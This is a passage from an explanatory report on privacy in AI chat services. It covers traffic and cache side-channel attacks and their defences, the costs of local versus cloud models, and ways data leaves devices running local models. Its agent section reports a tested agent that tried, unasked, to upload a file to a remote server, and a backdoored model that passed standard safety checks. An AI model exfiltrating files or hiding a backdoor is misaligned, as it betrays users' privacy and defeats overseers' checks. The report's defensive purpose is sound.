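The attack did worse on longer answers, because wrong words that fit the lengths accumulated. It also did worse on conversations unlike those in the attacker's collection. When the researchers expanded the legal test from 10 topics to 100, some of them rare, the success rate was still 98% for the chatbot built on GPT-4o and 88% for the API. But the attacker always knew which application the victim was using and had collected similar questions from it. Someone at the café who knew nothing about the person with the blood test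 would find this much harder.

### What a shared cache reveals to other customers

If a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the cache it built when it first read that text and start answering sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that reusing the cache for a 2,119-token beginning cut the time to the first token from 149.6 milliseconds to 32.8.

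If a provider's customers share a cache, one customer can guess how another's request begins, send that text and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a request with the same beginning. The attacker needs no access to the victim's network. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the strength of the leak varies with the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware.

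Guessing free text this way is hopeless on systems that store the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, because the attacker has to get all 16 right at once. Addagada points out that standard forms are easier to guess. If a clinic's app puts every lab report into the same template, someone who knows the template has to guess only the patient number. Checking whether one number is in the cache takes a single request.

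*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports timing tests of 17 providers' APIs in September and October 2024. The tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI shared the cache for a model that converts text into numbers for search, but kept GPT-4o mini's cache within each customer's organization. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations.

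Giving each customer a separate cache removes the signal but also the time saved when customers send the same text. Addagada proposes separating only the part of a request that differs between customers, and calculates that this would keep an estimated 93% of the benefit in a typical case. The defence was tested only in simulations. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the shared cache but delays the first token so that a cached request looks like an uncached one. In tests on three models, the attack's accuracy fell close to that of guessing. Users lose some of the cache's speed, but the first token still arrived sooner than with the other defences compared.

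### Hiding the size and timing of answers

Defences against network eavesdroppers can change the size, number or timing of packets. In the table, the "topic score" is the *Whisper Leak* measure for GPT-4o mini, one of the models that the tested defences protected least. The other figures show how often Wei and colleagues identified one of the 50 medical questions when the chatbot used REST, the most exposed method.

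| Defence | Topic score | Questions identified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a random amount of padding | 97.5% to 92.9% | 100% to 27% | 5 to 8 times as much data for the text |
| Padding every packet to the same size | Not tested | 100% to 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times as much data for the text |
| Grouping tokens | 98.2% to 94.8% with 5 per packet | 100% to 52% with 20 steps per packet | Text appears in jumps |
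| Adding fake packets | 98.1% to 93.3% | Not tested | 2 to 3 times as much traffic |

The 230-fold increase is so large because it counts only the text, and a token is only a few bytes long. Padding each packet to 1,024 bytes would make a 300-token answer only about 300 kilobytes, less than many photographs. DeepSeek's API already adds about 264 bytes of formatting to each token, so its total traffic would grow roughly fivefold. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would still notice the expense.

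Padding does not hide timing. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier identified the right kind of prompt 67% of the time with both packet sizes and timing, 59% without packet sizes, and 60% without timing. In the *NETECHO* tests, a padded GPT-4o answer revealed almost nothing about its topic, but a padded DeepSeek answer still revealed the topic 54% to 73% of the time because the number of tokens arriving together remained visible.

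Grouping tokens worked better for most models than the table suggests. McDonald and Bar Or found that sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, though they could not explain why GPT-4o mini was an exception. Fake packets may work only in large numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy changed little in most set-ups with one fake packet for every five real ones, but fell to between 12% and 39% with one for every real packet.

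Random delays would obscure the timing of packets, but they would also slow down the answer and leave packet sizes unchanged. McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets for that reason and did not measure the effect of delays.

Sending the whole answer at once removes the pattern of individual tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait six seconds for a 300-token answer instead of reading along. The eavesdropper would still see the total size and the waiting time. As a rough guide to how much that reveals, Pouryousef and colleagues used two measures of an answer's total volume to identify the right kind of prompt 37% of the time, about twice as often as guessing.

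### What providers changed

Cloudflare, which also hosts models, added random padding after the 2024 attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers about *Whisper Leak* in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each token, and Microsoft and Mistral adopted similar fixes, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*.

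Microsoft says the attack is no longer a practical risk on its service. McDonald and Bar Or, who work there, broadly agree, although their classifier still scored 92.9% on padded traffic. They did not publish a false alarm rate for that traffic. In the main test, the same model without padding had a similar score, 93.4%, and a projected precision of 2.3% when the classifier caught a tenth of the targets. Microsoft's judgement is therefore plausible for this classifier, but a better classifier could make the attack a practical risk.

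None of the later studies defeats the strongest protection now in use. Zhang and colleagues found that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots both group and pad their answers, but did not attack these chatbots. They describe OpenAI's API as unpadded, which conflicts with McDonald and Bar Or's account of the August fix. Zhang's team may have recorded its traffic before OpenAI made the change.

Their most important finding for users of other apps is that a provider's padding may not reach the user's device. The padding protects only the connection between the provider and the app's server. If the letter-writing app's server removes it and passes the answer on one token at a time, the café's Wi-Fi carries the same revealing sequence of packet sizes as it did before the provider added padding. Many common tools for building chatbots work this way, and users have no easy way to tell.

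## What local models cost in quality, time, energy and money

If the person in the example runs the blood test request on their own laptop, the answer doesn't travel over the café's Wi-Fi and no provider has anything to store. But the model is smaller and may give a worse answer, and they have to supply the computer and the electricity. Published comparisons of local and cloud models disagree sharply. In one, local models come close to the best cloud model at about 1/800 of the price. In another, they take minutes to do tasks that cloud models finish in seconds. The results differ mainly because the studies used models of different sizes, tested different kinds of tasks and left out different costs.

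### How many questions a local model can answer

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025, since revised) is the largest comparison. It tested more than 20 local models on eight kinds of processor, counting a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters, whatever its total. The models answered just over a million questions that call for a single reply. About half came from WildChat, the chatbot collection described earlier, and most of the rest from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The other 38,500 were multiple-choice questions from two tests for AI models, MMLU Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

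In the paper, the best single local model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3% of questions. For 88.7% of questions, at least one local model succeeded. To reach that 88.7%, a user would have to keep all the models on hand and know before asking each question which of them would get it right.

With so many models, it is easy for at least one to be right. On a question with ten possible answers, at least one of 20 people guessing at random would be right 88% of the time. Models do better than guessing and often make the same mistakes as each other, but luck probably accounts for some of the 88.7%. The paper's figures also conflict. In the main results, at least one local model solved 88% of the NaturalReasoning questions, but in the appendix's breakdown by subject, the figure is 63%.

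Always picking the best local model for each question beat the cloud on three of the four question sets. But the cloud scores on those sets equal those of the best single cloud model, so models seem to have been picked question by question only on the local side.

The 71.3% is not a share of the million questions either. It matches the plain average of the model's scores on the four sets, so the 38,500 multiple-choice questions count for as much as the million others. Weighting every question equally would give about 76%. The separate scores tell a user more:

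| Questions | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-14B | Best of three cloud models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (WildChat) | 89% | 49% | 90% |
| Reasoning (NaturalReasoning) | 65% | 60% | 83% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 78% | 76% | 87% |
| Graduate level (SuperGPQA) | 55% | 56% | 67% |

At 4 bits per parameter, GPT-OSS-120B takes about 60 gigabytes, and the researchers ran it on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. The 16-gigabyte laptop from the start could hold Qwen3-14B, which averaged 60%, but only as a compressed copy. In a separate test on SuperGPQA, Qwen3-14B scored 54.5% at 16 bits per parameter and 49.0% at 4 bits. The 4-bit score was still slightly better than that of a 4-billion-parameter model at full precision, so a large compressed model usually makes better use of memory than a small uncompressed one.

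The chat scores are the least certain because chat requests have no answer key. An AI judge compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and a win or tie counted as a success. The judge is GPT-4o in one part of the paper and Qwen3-235B itself in another. By the same standard, GPT-5 scored only 82%, less than the local model GPT-OSS-120B. This is more likely because the test can't separate strong models than because the local model was better.

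GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 89% of WildChat requests about the work of health professionals, 79% of MMLU Pro questions in that field and 48% of SuperGPQA questions. Explaining the HbA1c figure in the blood test is closer to the chat requests than to a graduate examination, but a judge that compares two answers may not detect a medical error that both contain.

The best local model scored 23% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 71% in 2025. Part of the gain came from larger computers, since the 2023 model could fit in 24 gigabytes of memory. The comparison uses the leading cloud models of October 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Their makers have since released much stronger models, so the table doesn't show the current gap between local and cloud models.

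### Agent tasks

An agent has to choose tools, read the results and decide what to do next, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, with a small local model in place of a cloud model. They replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. One test, PinchBench, has 23 practical tasks such as scheduling and handling email. The other, GAIA, has questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning.

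| Assistant and test | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9B model swapped in | 9B model, system retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, PinchBench | 96% | 62% | 88% |
| Hermes Agent, PinchBench | 94% | 69% | 88% |
| OpenClaw, GAIA | 58% | 19% | 42% |
| Hermes Agent, GAIA | 55% | 22% | 41% |

The swap lowered scores by 25 to 39 percentage points. The researchers attribute much of this to the software around the model, because its instructions, tool descriptions and settings suit the cloud model it was built for. They rebuilt those parts around the 9-billion-parameter model with their system, OpenJarvis, and recovered more than half of the loss. The remaining gap was 6 to 8 points on PinchBench and 14 to 17 on GAIA.

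The paper's best-known result, an average gap of only 3.2 points, comes from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B. It averaged 80.3% across eight sets of agent tasks, compared with 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take 122 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of a 128-gigabyte machine. One of the eight sets has only 15 tasks but counts for an eighth of the average, and Qwen outscored Claude on it. Without that set, the gap is 4.6 points.

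According to the abstract, the 3.2 points come from an automatic tuning method, but the full results list that score for the model before this tuning. In each round of tuning, a cloud model reads records of the local assistant's past runs, groups the failures by cause and proposes changes to the local model, its instructions, its tools or the software that runs it. The system tries each change on separate test tasks and keeps it if the targeted kind of failure becomes rarer and no other group of tasks gets worse by more than one point.

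After this tuning, Qwen3.5-9B's average score rose from 67.4% to 82.3%, 1.2 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. The model would probably improve less on a person's own mixture of tasks, because the researchers tuned it separately for each set of tasks and reported the best result from three cloud tutors. On GAIA, the tuned model still scored only 47%, against 62% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Tuning also sends data to the cloud, although the finished assistant runs without a cloud model. The data includes records of past runs, which can contain the user's requests and files. OpenJarvis removes personal identifiers and passwords from these records, leaves out sources that the user has marked as sensitive, and lets the user decide which other records to share. The Reddit experiment showed that text without identifiers can still reveal a lot about its author. A user can replace the cloud model with a larger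 local model for tuning, but the main experiments did not measure how well that works.

### How long an answer takes

The time until an answer is complete is roughly

delay = network + queue + P/r + A/w

where P is the number of tokens in the request, r is the number of tokens the machine reads per second, A is the number of tokens in the answer and w is the number it writes per second. With a local model, the network time is zero, and so is the queue unless the machine is busy with something else.

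Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PAAC*, a system that masks private details before a cloud model sees them, give speeds for a laptop of 1,384 tokens a second for reading and 76 for writing, at a power of 24 watts. For a request of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 300,

delay = 2,000/1,384 + 300/76 = 1.4 + 3.9 ≈ 5.4 seconds

and the energy is 5.4 × 24 ≈ 130 joules, or 0.036 watt-hours (Wh). The first words appear after about a second and a half. A cloud model that writes 50 tokens a second would need six seconds for the writing alone, so the laptop is not slow.

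It is quick because the model is small. The local model in *PAAC* has 4 billion parameters and does badly on agent tasks when it works alone. Yuan and colleagues found that it completed 49% of a set of airline customer-service tasks, compared with 89% for the cloud model Gemini 3 Flash. On 20 GAIA tasks, it completed 5%, compared with 48% for Gemini.

Better local models need better hardware. The OpenJarvis study timed several machines on requests of about 32,000 tokens with answers of about 4,000. If the same speeds and power hold for shorter requests, the example with 2,000 and 300 tokens works out as follows:

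| Machine and approximate price in April 2026 | Model | Average on agent tasks | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Mini M4, 24 GB, $999 | Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 37 s | 1,900 J |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT graphics card, $599 | Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6 s | 1,500 J |
| Mac Studio M4 Max, 128 GB, $3,499 | Qwen3.5-122B | 80% | 7 s | 790 J |
| RTX 6000 Pro graphics card, $8,900 | Qwen3.5-35B | 77% | Under 1 s | 380 J |

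The graphics card prices do not include the rest of the computer. The two larger models can generate text quickly despite their size because they are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 10 billion and 3 billion respectively.

Long requests delay the start of a reply. The Mac Mini needed 90 seconds to process 32,000 tokens before it could generate a word. Many models also generate reasoning before they answer, and each reasoning token takes as long as any other. At 76 tokens a second, 3,000 tokens of reasoning would add 39 seconds to the laptop's reply.

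Phones are slower still. In *Intelligence per Watt*, an iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits took 37 seconds per question and got 38% right. A Mac Studio with the same model took 3.5 seconds and got 44.5% right.

### When local models took minutes

*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) found far less favourable results for local models. System dynamics models how the parts of a system, such as a fishery or an epidemic, affect one another. In most of the main benchmark's 53 tests, the AI model must read a passage and list, in a strict format, which quantities increase or decrease which others. The local models ran on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, a configuration Apple no longer lists.

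The best local model, Kimi K2.5, passed 77% of the tests, and the best cloud model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 89%. Local models averaged 150 to 260 seconds per test, while the three leading cloud models averaged 17 to 51 seconds. These averages exclude local requests that got stuck for more than an hour.

The average score hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K2.5 did about as well as the cloud models at turning a passage into a diagram, with 23 of 24 correct. When it had to add to an existing diagram without changing the rest, it passed only one of eight tests, while two cloud models passed all eight. Local models tended to drop existing links and invent new ones. In a second benchmark, models had to read 80,000 to 146,000 tokens to find errors in a system model. The best local models succeeded half the time, and some set-ups ran out of memory.

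Leitch also calculates that the best local models for each kind of test would together pass 91% of the tests, more than any cloud model. This figure, like the 88.7% in *Intelligence per Watt*, assumes a perfect choice of model, and Leitch chose the models after seeing the results.

In the OpenJarvis study, by contrast, local systems finished agent tasks about four times as fast as cloud ones. Model size explains much of the difference between the two results. Kimi K2.5 occupies about 250 gigabytes even after heavy compression, twice as much as the largest model in the OpenJarvis study. The tasks also differ, since Leitch's tests need a single reply, while an agent may call its model dozens of times, and a cloud agent faces network and queueing delays on every call. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that cloud services can be faster for single prompts.

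Hardware affects speed and energy use even when the model stays the same. As a check on their main results, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran several open models as agents on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory and on a server with eight data-centre GPUs. The Mac took about 11 times as long as the server and used two to three times as much energy. It ran compressed copies of the models, and its accuracy was only about two points lower.

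### Energy and the advantage of a busy server

Leitch estimates that a local answer uses 5.9 to 10.3 Wh and a cloud answer 1.6 Wh, but measured neither. The local figures are the time each answer took multiplied by an assumed power draw of 140 watts. The cloud figure is an assumed 800 tokens multiplied by a flat rate per token, so it is the same for every cloud model and would be too low for one that reasons at length before answering. Leitch gives the cloud figure a margin of error of 50% either way.

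The direction is plausible, though, because a busy server can process many requests at once, while a laptop usually has only one user's question to answer. Processing requests together, called batching, saves energy because each load of the model's weights from memory serves all of them. In *Intelligence per Watt*, an 8-billion-parameter model on a data-centre GPU used 6,449 joules per question when it handled one at a time and 548 when it handled 64 together.

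Data-centre processors are also more efficient even without batching. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured accuracy per joule, which is the share of questions a model gets right divided by the average energy per question. When both machines handled one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 processor scored 1.6 to 2.3 times as high as a Mac with an M4 Max chip. Combined with the effect of batching, this means GPT-OSS-120B would use about a thirtieth as much energy on a busy B200 as on the Mac. This estimate leaves out cooling and the rest of the server, but they would have to multiply the energy use many times over to close the gap.

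The introduction to the OpenJarvis paper wrongly says that cloud AI uses orders of magnitude more energy per token than local AI. It cites *Intelligence per Watt*, which found that the same model uses less energy in the cloud. A local model can still save energy if it is much smaller than the cloud model it replaces. The laptop in the *PAAC* example used 0.036 Wh, far below Leitch's estimate for a cloud answer, but it ran a much weaker model and wrote 300 tokens instead of 800.

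The paper's title refers to a related measure, accuracy divided by power, which can mislead a user who cares about the electricity bill. A slow device that draws little power scores well even if it runs much longer. By that measure, the iPhone was seven times as efficient as the Mac running the same model, but per joule it was only twice as efficient.

The energy figures are rough. *Intelligence per Watt* gives the M4 Max's power draw as 240 watts with a small model, while the energy and times in the OpenJarvis study work out to about 110 watts for the same chip with a large one.

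A server has to be busy to keep its energy advantage. Leitch estimates that a company whose own GPU servers were busy only 30% of the time would use about twice as much energy per query as it would with Macs, because the servers draw so much power while idle. That estimate also relies on assumed power figures. A large provider can keep its servers busy by pooling requests from millions of customers.

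### What a mixture of local and cloud models could save

Most people would not have to choose one kind of model for everything. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million requests, in which a router could send each one to one of four small models on Macs or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. The small models could answer 80.7% of the requests correctly. Compared with sending everything to the large model, the savings were:

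| Router | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 74% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64% | 59% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48% | 45% |

The results for the imperfect routers follow almost entirely from the simulation's assumptions. The simulation sends every misjudged request to the large model, so a router that is right 80% of the time gets 80% of the possible saving (0.8 × 74% = 59%). These mistakes cost money but never make an answer worse. A real router would also send some hard questions to a small model, and the user might not notice when the answer was wrong.

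The 59% saving comes from small models being cheaper than large ones, not from owning a computer. The researchers priced the small models at what OpenRouter, the gateway described earlier, charged for them in August 2025, so a user could get much the same saving by calling small models in the cloud.

The share of requests that stay on the device is the more useful number for privacy. With the 80% router, it would be about 65% (0.8 × 80.7%), so roughly one request in three would still go to the cloud. This router also chooses by difficulty rather than sensitivity, so it could easily send the blood test request to the cloud.

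### When the hardware pays for itself

The OpenJarvis study estimates that a local answer costs about a thousandth of a cent and an answer from Claude Opus 4.6 costs 0.9 cents, which is where the figure "800 times cheaper" comes from. The comparison counts only fees paid to other companies and treats the local model's own work as free. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report hardware and electricity separately.

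Even if it counts only fees, the figure looks too low. The paper lists web searches at 0.5 to 1 cent each, so one paid search would cost several hundred times the reported average for a local answer. More than a third of the 508 tasks involve research that depends on web searches. The researchers may have used free search allowances or left out the search fees.

A buyer needs to know how many requests it takes for the savings to cover the price of the machine. That number is

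N = H / (p − e)

where H is the price of the hardware, p is the cloud price of a request and e is the cost of the electricity to answer it locally. The table assumes electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and 100 requests a day. For the comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6, it uses the energy that the OpenJarvis study gives for a long request.

| Purchase | What it replaces | Cloud price per request | Requests to break even | Time at 100 a day |
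|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Mini, $999, with Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 cents | 133,000 | 3.7 years |
| Mac Studio, $3,499, with Qwen3.5-122B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 cents | 417,000 | 11 years |
| The same Mac Studio | Claude Opus 4.6, if a request cost 10 cents | 10 cents | 35,000 | 1 year |
| Mac Studio, $3,499, with GPT-OSS-120B | The same model in the cloud, 2,000 tokens in and 300 out | 0.05 cents | 8 million | 220 years |

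The third row is there because 0.9 cents is probably too low for a long agent request. At OpenRouter's August 2025 prices, a request with 32,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens would have cost 1.1 cents even with Qwen3-235B, an open model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also say that heavy users of cloud assistants spend thousands of dollars a year. At 0.9 cents a request, a yearly bill of $2,000 would mean about 600 requests a day. Someone who does spend that much would recover the price of the Mac Studio in less than two years, if its answers were good enough to replace the cloud model's.

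The Mac Mini is the cheapest complete computer in the table, but it would need almost nine minutes for each long request, so 100 long requests a day would keep it running for more than 14 hours. Its model is also the weakest of the three. Tuning the model would help and typically costs $15.60 in cloud fees for each kind of task, which adds little to the price.

The last row assumes that GPT-OSS-120B draws about as much power as Qwen3.5-122B, but electricity hardly affects the result. Cloud companies charge so little for open models that buying a computer just to avoid their fees makes no financial sense. API prices have changed since these studies, but a buyer can put the current ones into the formula. Someone who pays a flat $20 a month for a chatbot doesn't need the formula, since they would take more than 14 years to spend $3,499.

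H is zero for a person who already owns a suitable computer. If the person with the blood test has a laptop like the one in the *PAAC* example, the electricity for a thousand requests of 2,000 tokens would cost less than one cent.

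## What can still leave a device that runs its own model

If the person with the blood test uses a model on their own laptop, the computation stays there. Zahn's *Ollama und LM Studio* explains that a model without tools can't open a connection or send anything. But the app that runs the model can, and so can the operating system and any tools the model is allowed to use. Parts of the request may therefore leave the laptop even if the answer is written entirely on it.

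### What the software sends by itself

Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded the network traffic of Ollama, a popular program for running local models, and found that the text of conversations did not go to a cloud provider. Some client software used with Ollama did send details that identify the machine, and it silently resent the whole conversation when a request failed. Resending is harmless if the model server is on the same laptop, but if the server is on another computer, every retry puts another copy of the conversation on the network.

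Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All also contact sites such as Hugging Face for model downloads, updates and telemetry (reports on how people use the software), according to Splunk's *Local LLM Framework DNS Query*, a rule for monitoring company computers. A download contains no chat text, but it gives the site the user's network address and the name of the model. Someone who downloads a model trained for diabetes advice therefore reveals an interest in diabetes.

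Trinh, in *How to verify your AI tool makes zero network calls (Wireshark guide)*, adds licence checks and crash reports to the list, and says that Gradio, a toolkit for building AI apps, sends usage data by default. Crash reports may reveal the most. Ibrahim and colleagues found more than a dozen readable copies of each prompt in the program's memory, so a crash report that included some of that memory could contain part of the blood test.

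This evidence on usage reporting is anecdotal, drawn from individual testers and short technical guides. It can show that a program sent something on one machine, but not how often such reports contain people's words. A new version of the program can also change what it sends.

### Tools that use the internet

When a local model searches the web, a useful query often has to include the most private words in the user's request. The model might search for "HbA1c 58 mmol/mol diabetes letter to employer", for example. The search company receives those words along with the laptop's network address, which it may already associate with the person's earlier searches. The operator of any site the model then opens can also see the visit.

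Agents can send whole files, because they can run commands. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as an agent with command-line access. Without being asked, the agent tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Zahn reports that Cohere says this happens less than once in 100,000 calls, that critics question how Cohere measured the rate, and that it is unclear whether anyone intended the behaviour. An agent that calls its model 500 times a day would make 100,000 calls in about seven months.

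Someone can also tamper with a model before the user downloads it. Ganglani cites a video demonstration in which a version of Qwen 2.5 with a hidden backdoor passed all 50 standard safety checks. Even a tampered model needs a tool to send data, so cutting off an agent's internet access protects against both problems if the block works. In *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, Bartlett (2026) reports that two of the fixes he tried "looked fine and did nothing".

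### Backups, hosted models and screen readers

If the laptop backs up the app's saved conversations to a cloud storage service, the blood test goes there too, even if the conversation took place offline. The storage company can read it unless the backup is encrypted with a key that only the user holds.

Some programs offer hosted models alongside local ones. Zahn recommends turning off the cloud functions in both Ollama and LM Studio. A developer can also make an app switch to a hosted model when the local one runs out of memory or the request is too long. A request with a lab report, a calendar and an old conversation attached is more likely to trigger this than a short question. If the app doesn't announce the switch, the whole request leaves the device without the user's knowledge, unlike when people deliberately divide their tasks between device and cloud. Tuning a local assistant with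 a cloud model, as OpenJarvis does, also sends records of past runs off the device.

The operating system may have its own assistant. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) objects that the assistants built into Android and Apple's iOS 27 capture what is on the screen and make it available to "whatever local database or remote server" they are using. The encrypted messaging app Signal now blocks these captures where it can, which does not yet include macOS. In 2025 it did the same with Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots.

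An assistant that reads Signal messages could presumably also read a local chat app's window. Whittaker's post describes the risk but does not measure how much screen content reaches Apple or Google. Signal's developers spent months examining phones to find out what the assistants do, and Whittaker complains that the companies' documentation is poor.

### Model servers open to strangers

Ollama runs a model as a server, a program that waits for requests from other programs. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach it. People often change one setting so they can use the model from their phones, which also lets any other device on the same network send requests without a password. The official package for Docker, a tool for running software in containers, uses this setting by default.

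A home router normally blocks incoming connections from the internet unless someone has set it to allow them, perhaps years ago for a game. Rented cloud servers may have nothing blocking these connections.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, measured how many of these servers anyone on the internet could reach. Every day from February 2025 to February 2026, apart from three days of failures, they tried Ollama's usual port (the numbered entrance for its traffic) at every address in IPv4, the older and still common internet addressing system. They asked each server that replied for its version and list of models, but sent no prompts.

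The researchers found 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 16,059 on the last day. Half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Internet companies reassign addresses, so one server can appear under several, and the total is not the number of servers.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, reports a similarly large total of 175,108 hosts over 293 days, 36% of which appeared only once. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a separate scan that found 10,600 public hosts. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers Censys saw were not on the usual port, so Xu and colleagues would have missed them. If that share still held in February 2026, about 21,000 servers were open on the last day of their study, far fewer than the yearly totals suggest.

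Many of these are not home computers. Xu and colleagues could classify 43% of the addresses by their registered names. Of those, 57% belonged to cloud or hosting companies and 22% were home or telecom connections. SentinelLABS classified hosts by network instead and put either 32% or 56% on telecom networks, depending on the method. None of the scans can count laptops that are reachable only from the same Wi-Fi network, which is the more likely problem for the person in the café.

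A stranger who reaches such a server can use the model at the owner's expense or delete it. Access alone doesn't expose the owner's old chats, which the chat app normally stores separately, but a security flaw could. Near the end of the study, about 9% of the servers with a readable version number were running a version that predates the fix for Probllama, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the machine. Some of these could be decoys that researchers set up to study attackers, because the most common version all year was the last one before that fix. But owners also rarely update. For each of five known flaws, less than 3% of the affected addresses later showed a fixed version.

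Another danger, according to SentinelLABS, is that a stranger may be able to learn what is in private documents just by asking a model with access to them for a summary. SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised support for tool calls. That figure overstates the danger, because a model can support tool calls without being connected to any tools or documents. Censys sent two harmless questions to each of the 10,600 hosts in its study, and 1,500 answered at least one.

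### A profile of one person on one device

An assistant is more useful when it knows a person's appointments, messages and habits, so developers build indexes that bring this information together. An index may link a person's clinic, diagnosis and employer in one place, so a thief or malware doesn't have to search thousands of emails for them. Keeping the index on the device protects it from a provider that might look through it, but makes the device a more valuable target.

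Disk encryption helps if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off. It does little against malware running under the user's account, or a partner who knows the passcode. A local app may also keep chats indefinitely, since no provider's 30-day rule applies. Deleting a chat may leave copies in the index and in backups.

### Google's on-device AI seal

Google announced the on-device AI seal on October 7, 2026, to protect such an index on Android phones. Android normally runs apps at the processor's lowest level of privilege. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs one level above them and controls their memory, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can read the apps' data.

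The Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* describes a further program, the hypervisor, which has more privilege than the kernel. It can set aside memory that the kernel can't read, and run a protected virtual machine there, which is in effect a small separate computer inside the phone. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, describe how the AI seal would use one to summarize someone's schedule:

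1. A database inside the protected machine holds the index of emails, messages and appointments in encrypted storage.
2. An assistant, also inside, searches the database for the relevant entries.
3. A model inside the machine writes the summary.
4. Outbound controls let only the finished answer pass to the main operating system.

The third step, running models inside the protected machine, was not ready at the announcement. Google describes it as something for "future integrations" with AICore, Android's service for on-device models.

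The design is meant to stop an attacker who has taken complete control of Android, for instance through a malicious app that exploits a flaw in the kernel. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes Google's earlier approach, which limited which other programs could communicate with the AI features. One permitted channel could only download approved models. The operating system enforced these limits, so an attacker who controlled it could presumably remove them.

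Google says the hypervisor has passed a formal security certification. SecurityWeek quotes a description of the certified level of security as resistant to "highly skilled, knowledgeable, well-motivated, and well-funded attackers". The certificate covers the hypervisor but not the assistants and databases that run on top of it. Several AI services share one protected machine, so their separation from each other depends on the AI seal's own access controls, not on the hypervisor.

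According to the Android Open Source Project, an attacker who controls Android can still refuse to run the protected machine or deny it memory. The attacker could presumably also read the answer once it reaches the main system, and the original emails and appointments in the ordinary email and calendar apps. Someone holding the unlocked phone can ask the assistant for the information. The AI seal does not protect a laptop running Ollama.

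### What could leave in the blood test example

Suppose the laptop writes both the explanation of the HbA1c figure and the letter. The table shows what could still leave.

| Route | What could leave | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Update check or model download | Network address, possibly the model's name | The software's maker or the model site |
| Web search | The HbA1c figure, "diabetes", the plan to write to an employer | The search company and any sites opened |
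| Agent with command-line access | Any file it can read, including the lab report | Whichever server the command names |
| Backup of chat history | The saved conversation and attachments | The storage company, if it can decrypt them |
| Silent switch to a hosted model | The whole request | The provider and any gateway |
| Assistant that reads the screen | Whatever is visible, such as the draft letter | Possibly the operating system's maker |

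Turning off search, cloud functions and backup for this one conversation would block most of the ways the diagnosis could leave the device. The explanation might be slightly worse without a web search, but a search isn't necessary for this letter.

### Checks that users and administrators can make

The simplest check is to disconnect the laptop from the internet and ask the app a question. If the app answers, it can run a model locally. It may still use a cloud model when online, and it may store usage reports and send them later.

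A packet capture shows which addresses the laptop contacts while online and how much it sends. Trinh explains how to make one with the free program Wireshark. The contents are usually encrypted, but the amount sent can show whether a long text could have left the laptop. A user could paste in 20,000 random letters, which no program can compress much below 12 kilobytes. If the laptop sends only 3 kilobytes in the next few minutes, the full text hasn't left in that time, though a short summary could have. A backup might run overnight, so the capture should continue for at least a day.

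Administrators can check DNS logs, which record the services that computers look up. Splunk's rule searches these logs for model sites such as Hugging Face and for cloud services such as Anthropic and OpenRouter. An entry shows that a computer looked up the service, but not what it sent.

Blocking traffic is more reliable than watching it. *Local AI Hub Privacy Setup* (Ganglani, 2026) recommends putting the AI computer on its own section of the network, refusing all outgoing connections by default and reading the firewall log to see what the software tried to contact. Bartlett's experience suggests then testing the block by having the agent itself try to open an ordinary website.

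A user can check for an open Ollama server by entering the laptop's network address followed by ":11434" in the browser of a phone on the same Wi-Fi. If Ollama responds, anyone else on that network can probably use it too. Xu and colleagues advise limiting Ollama to the computer or a private network, and requiring a login for any remote access.

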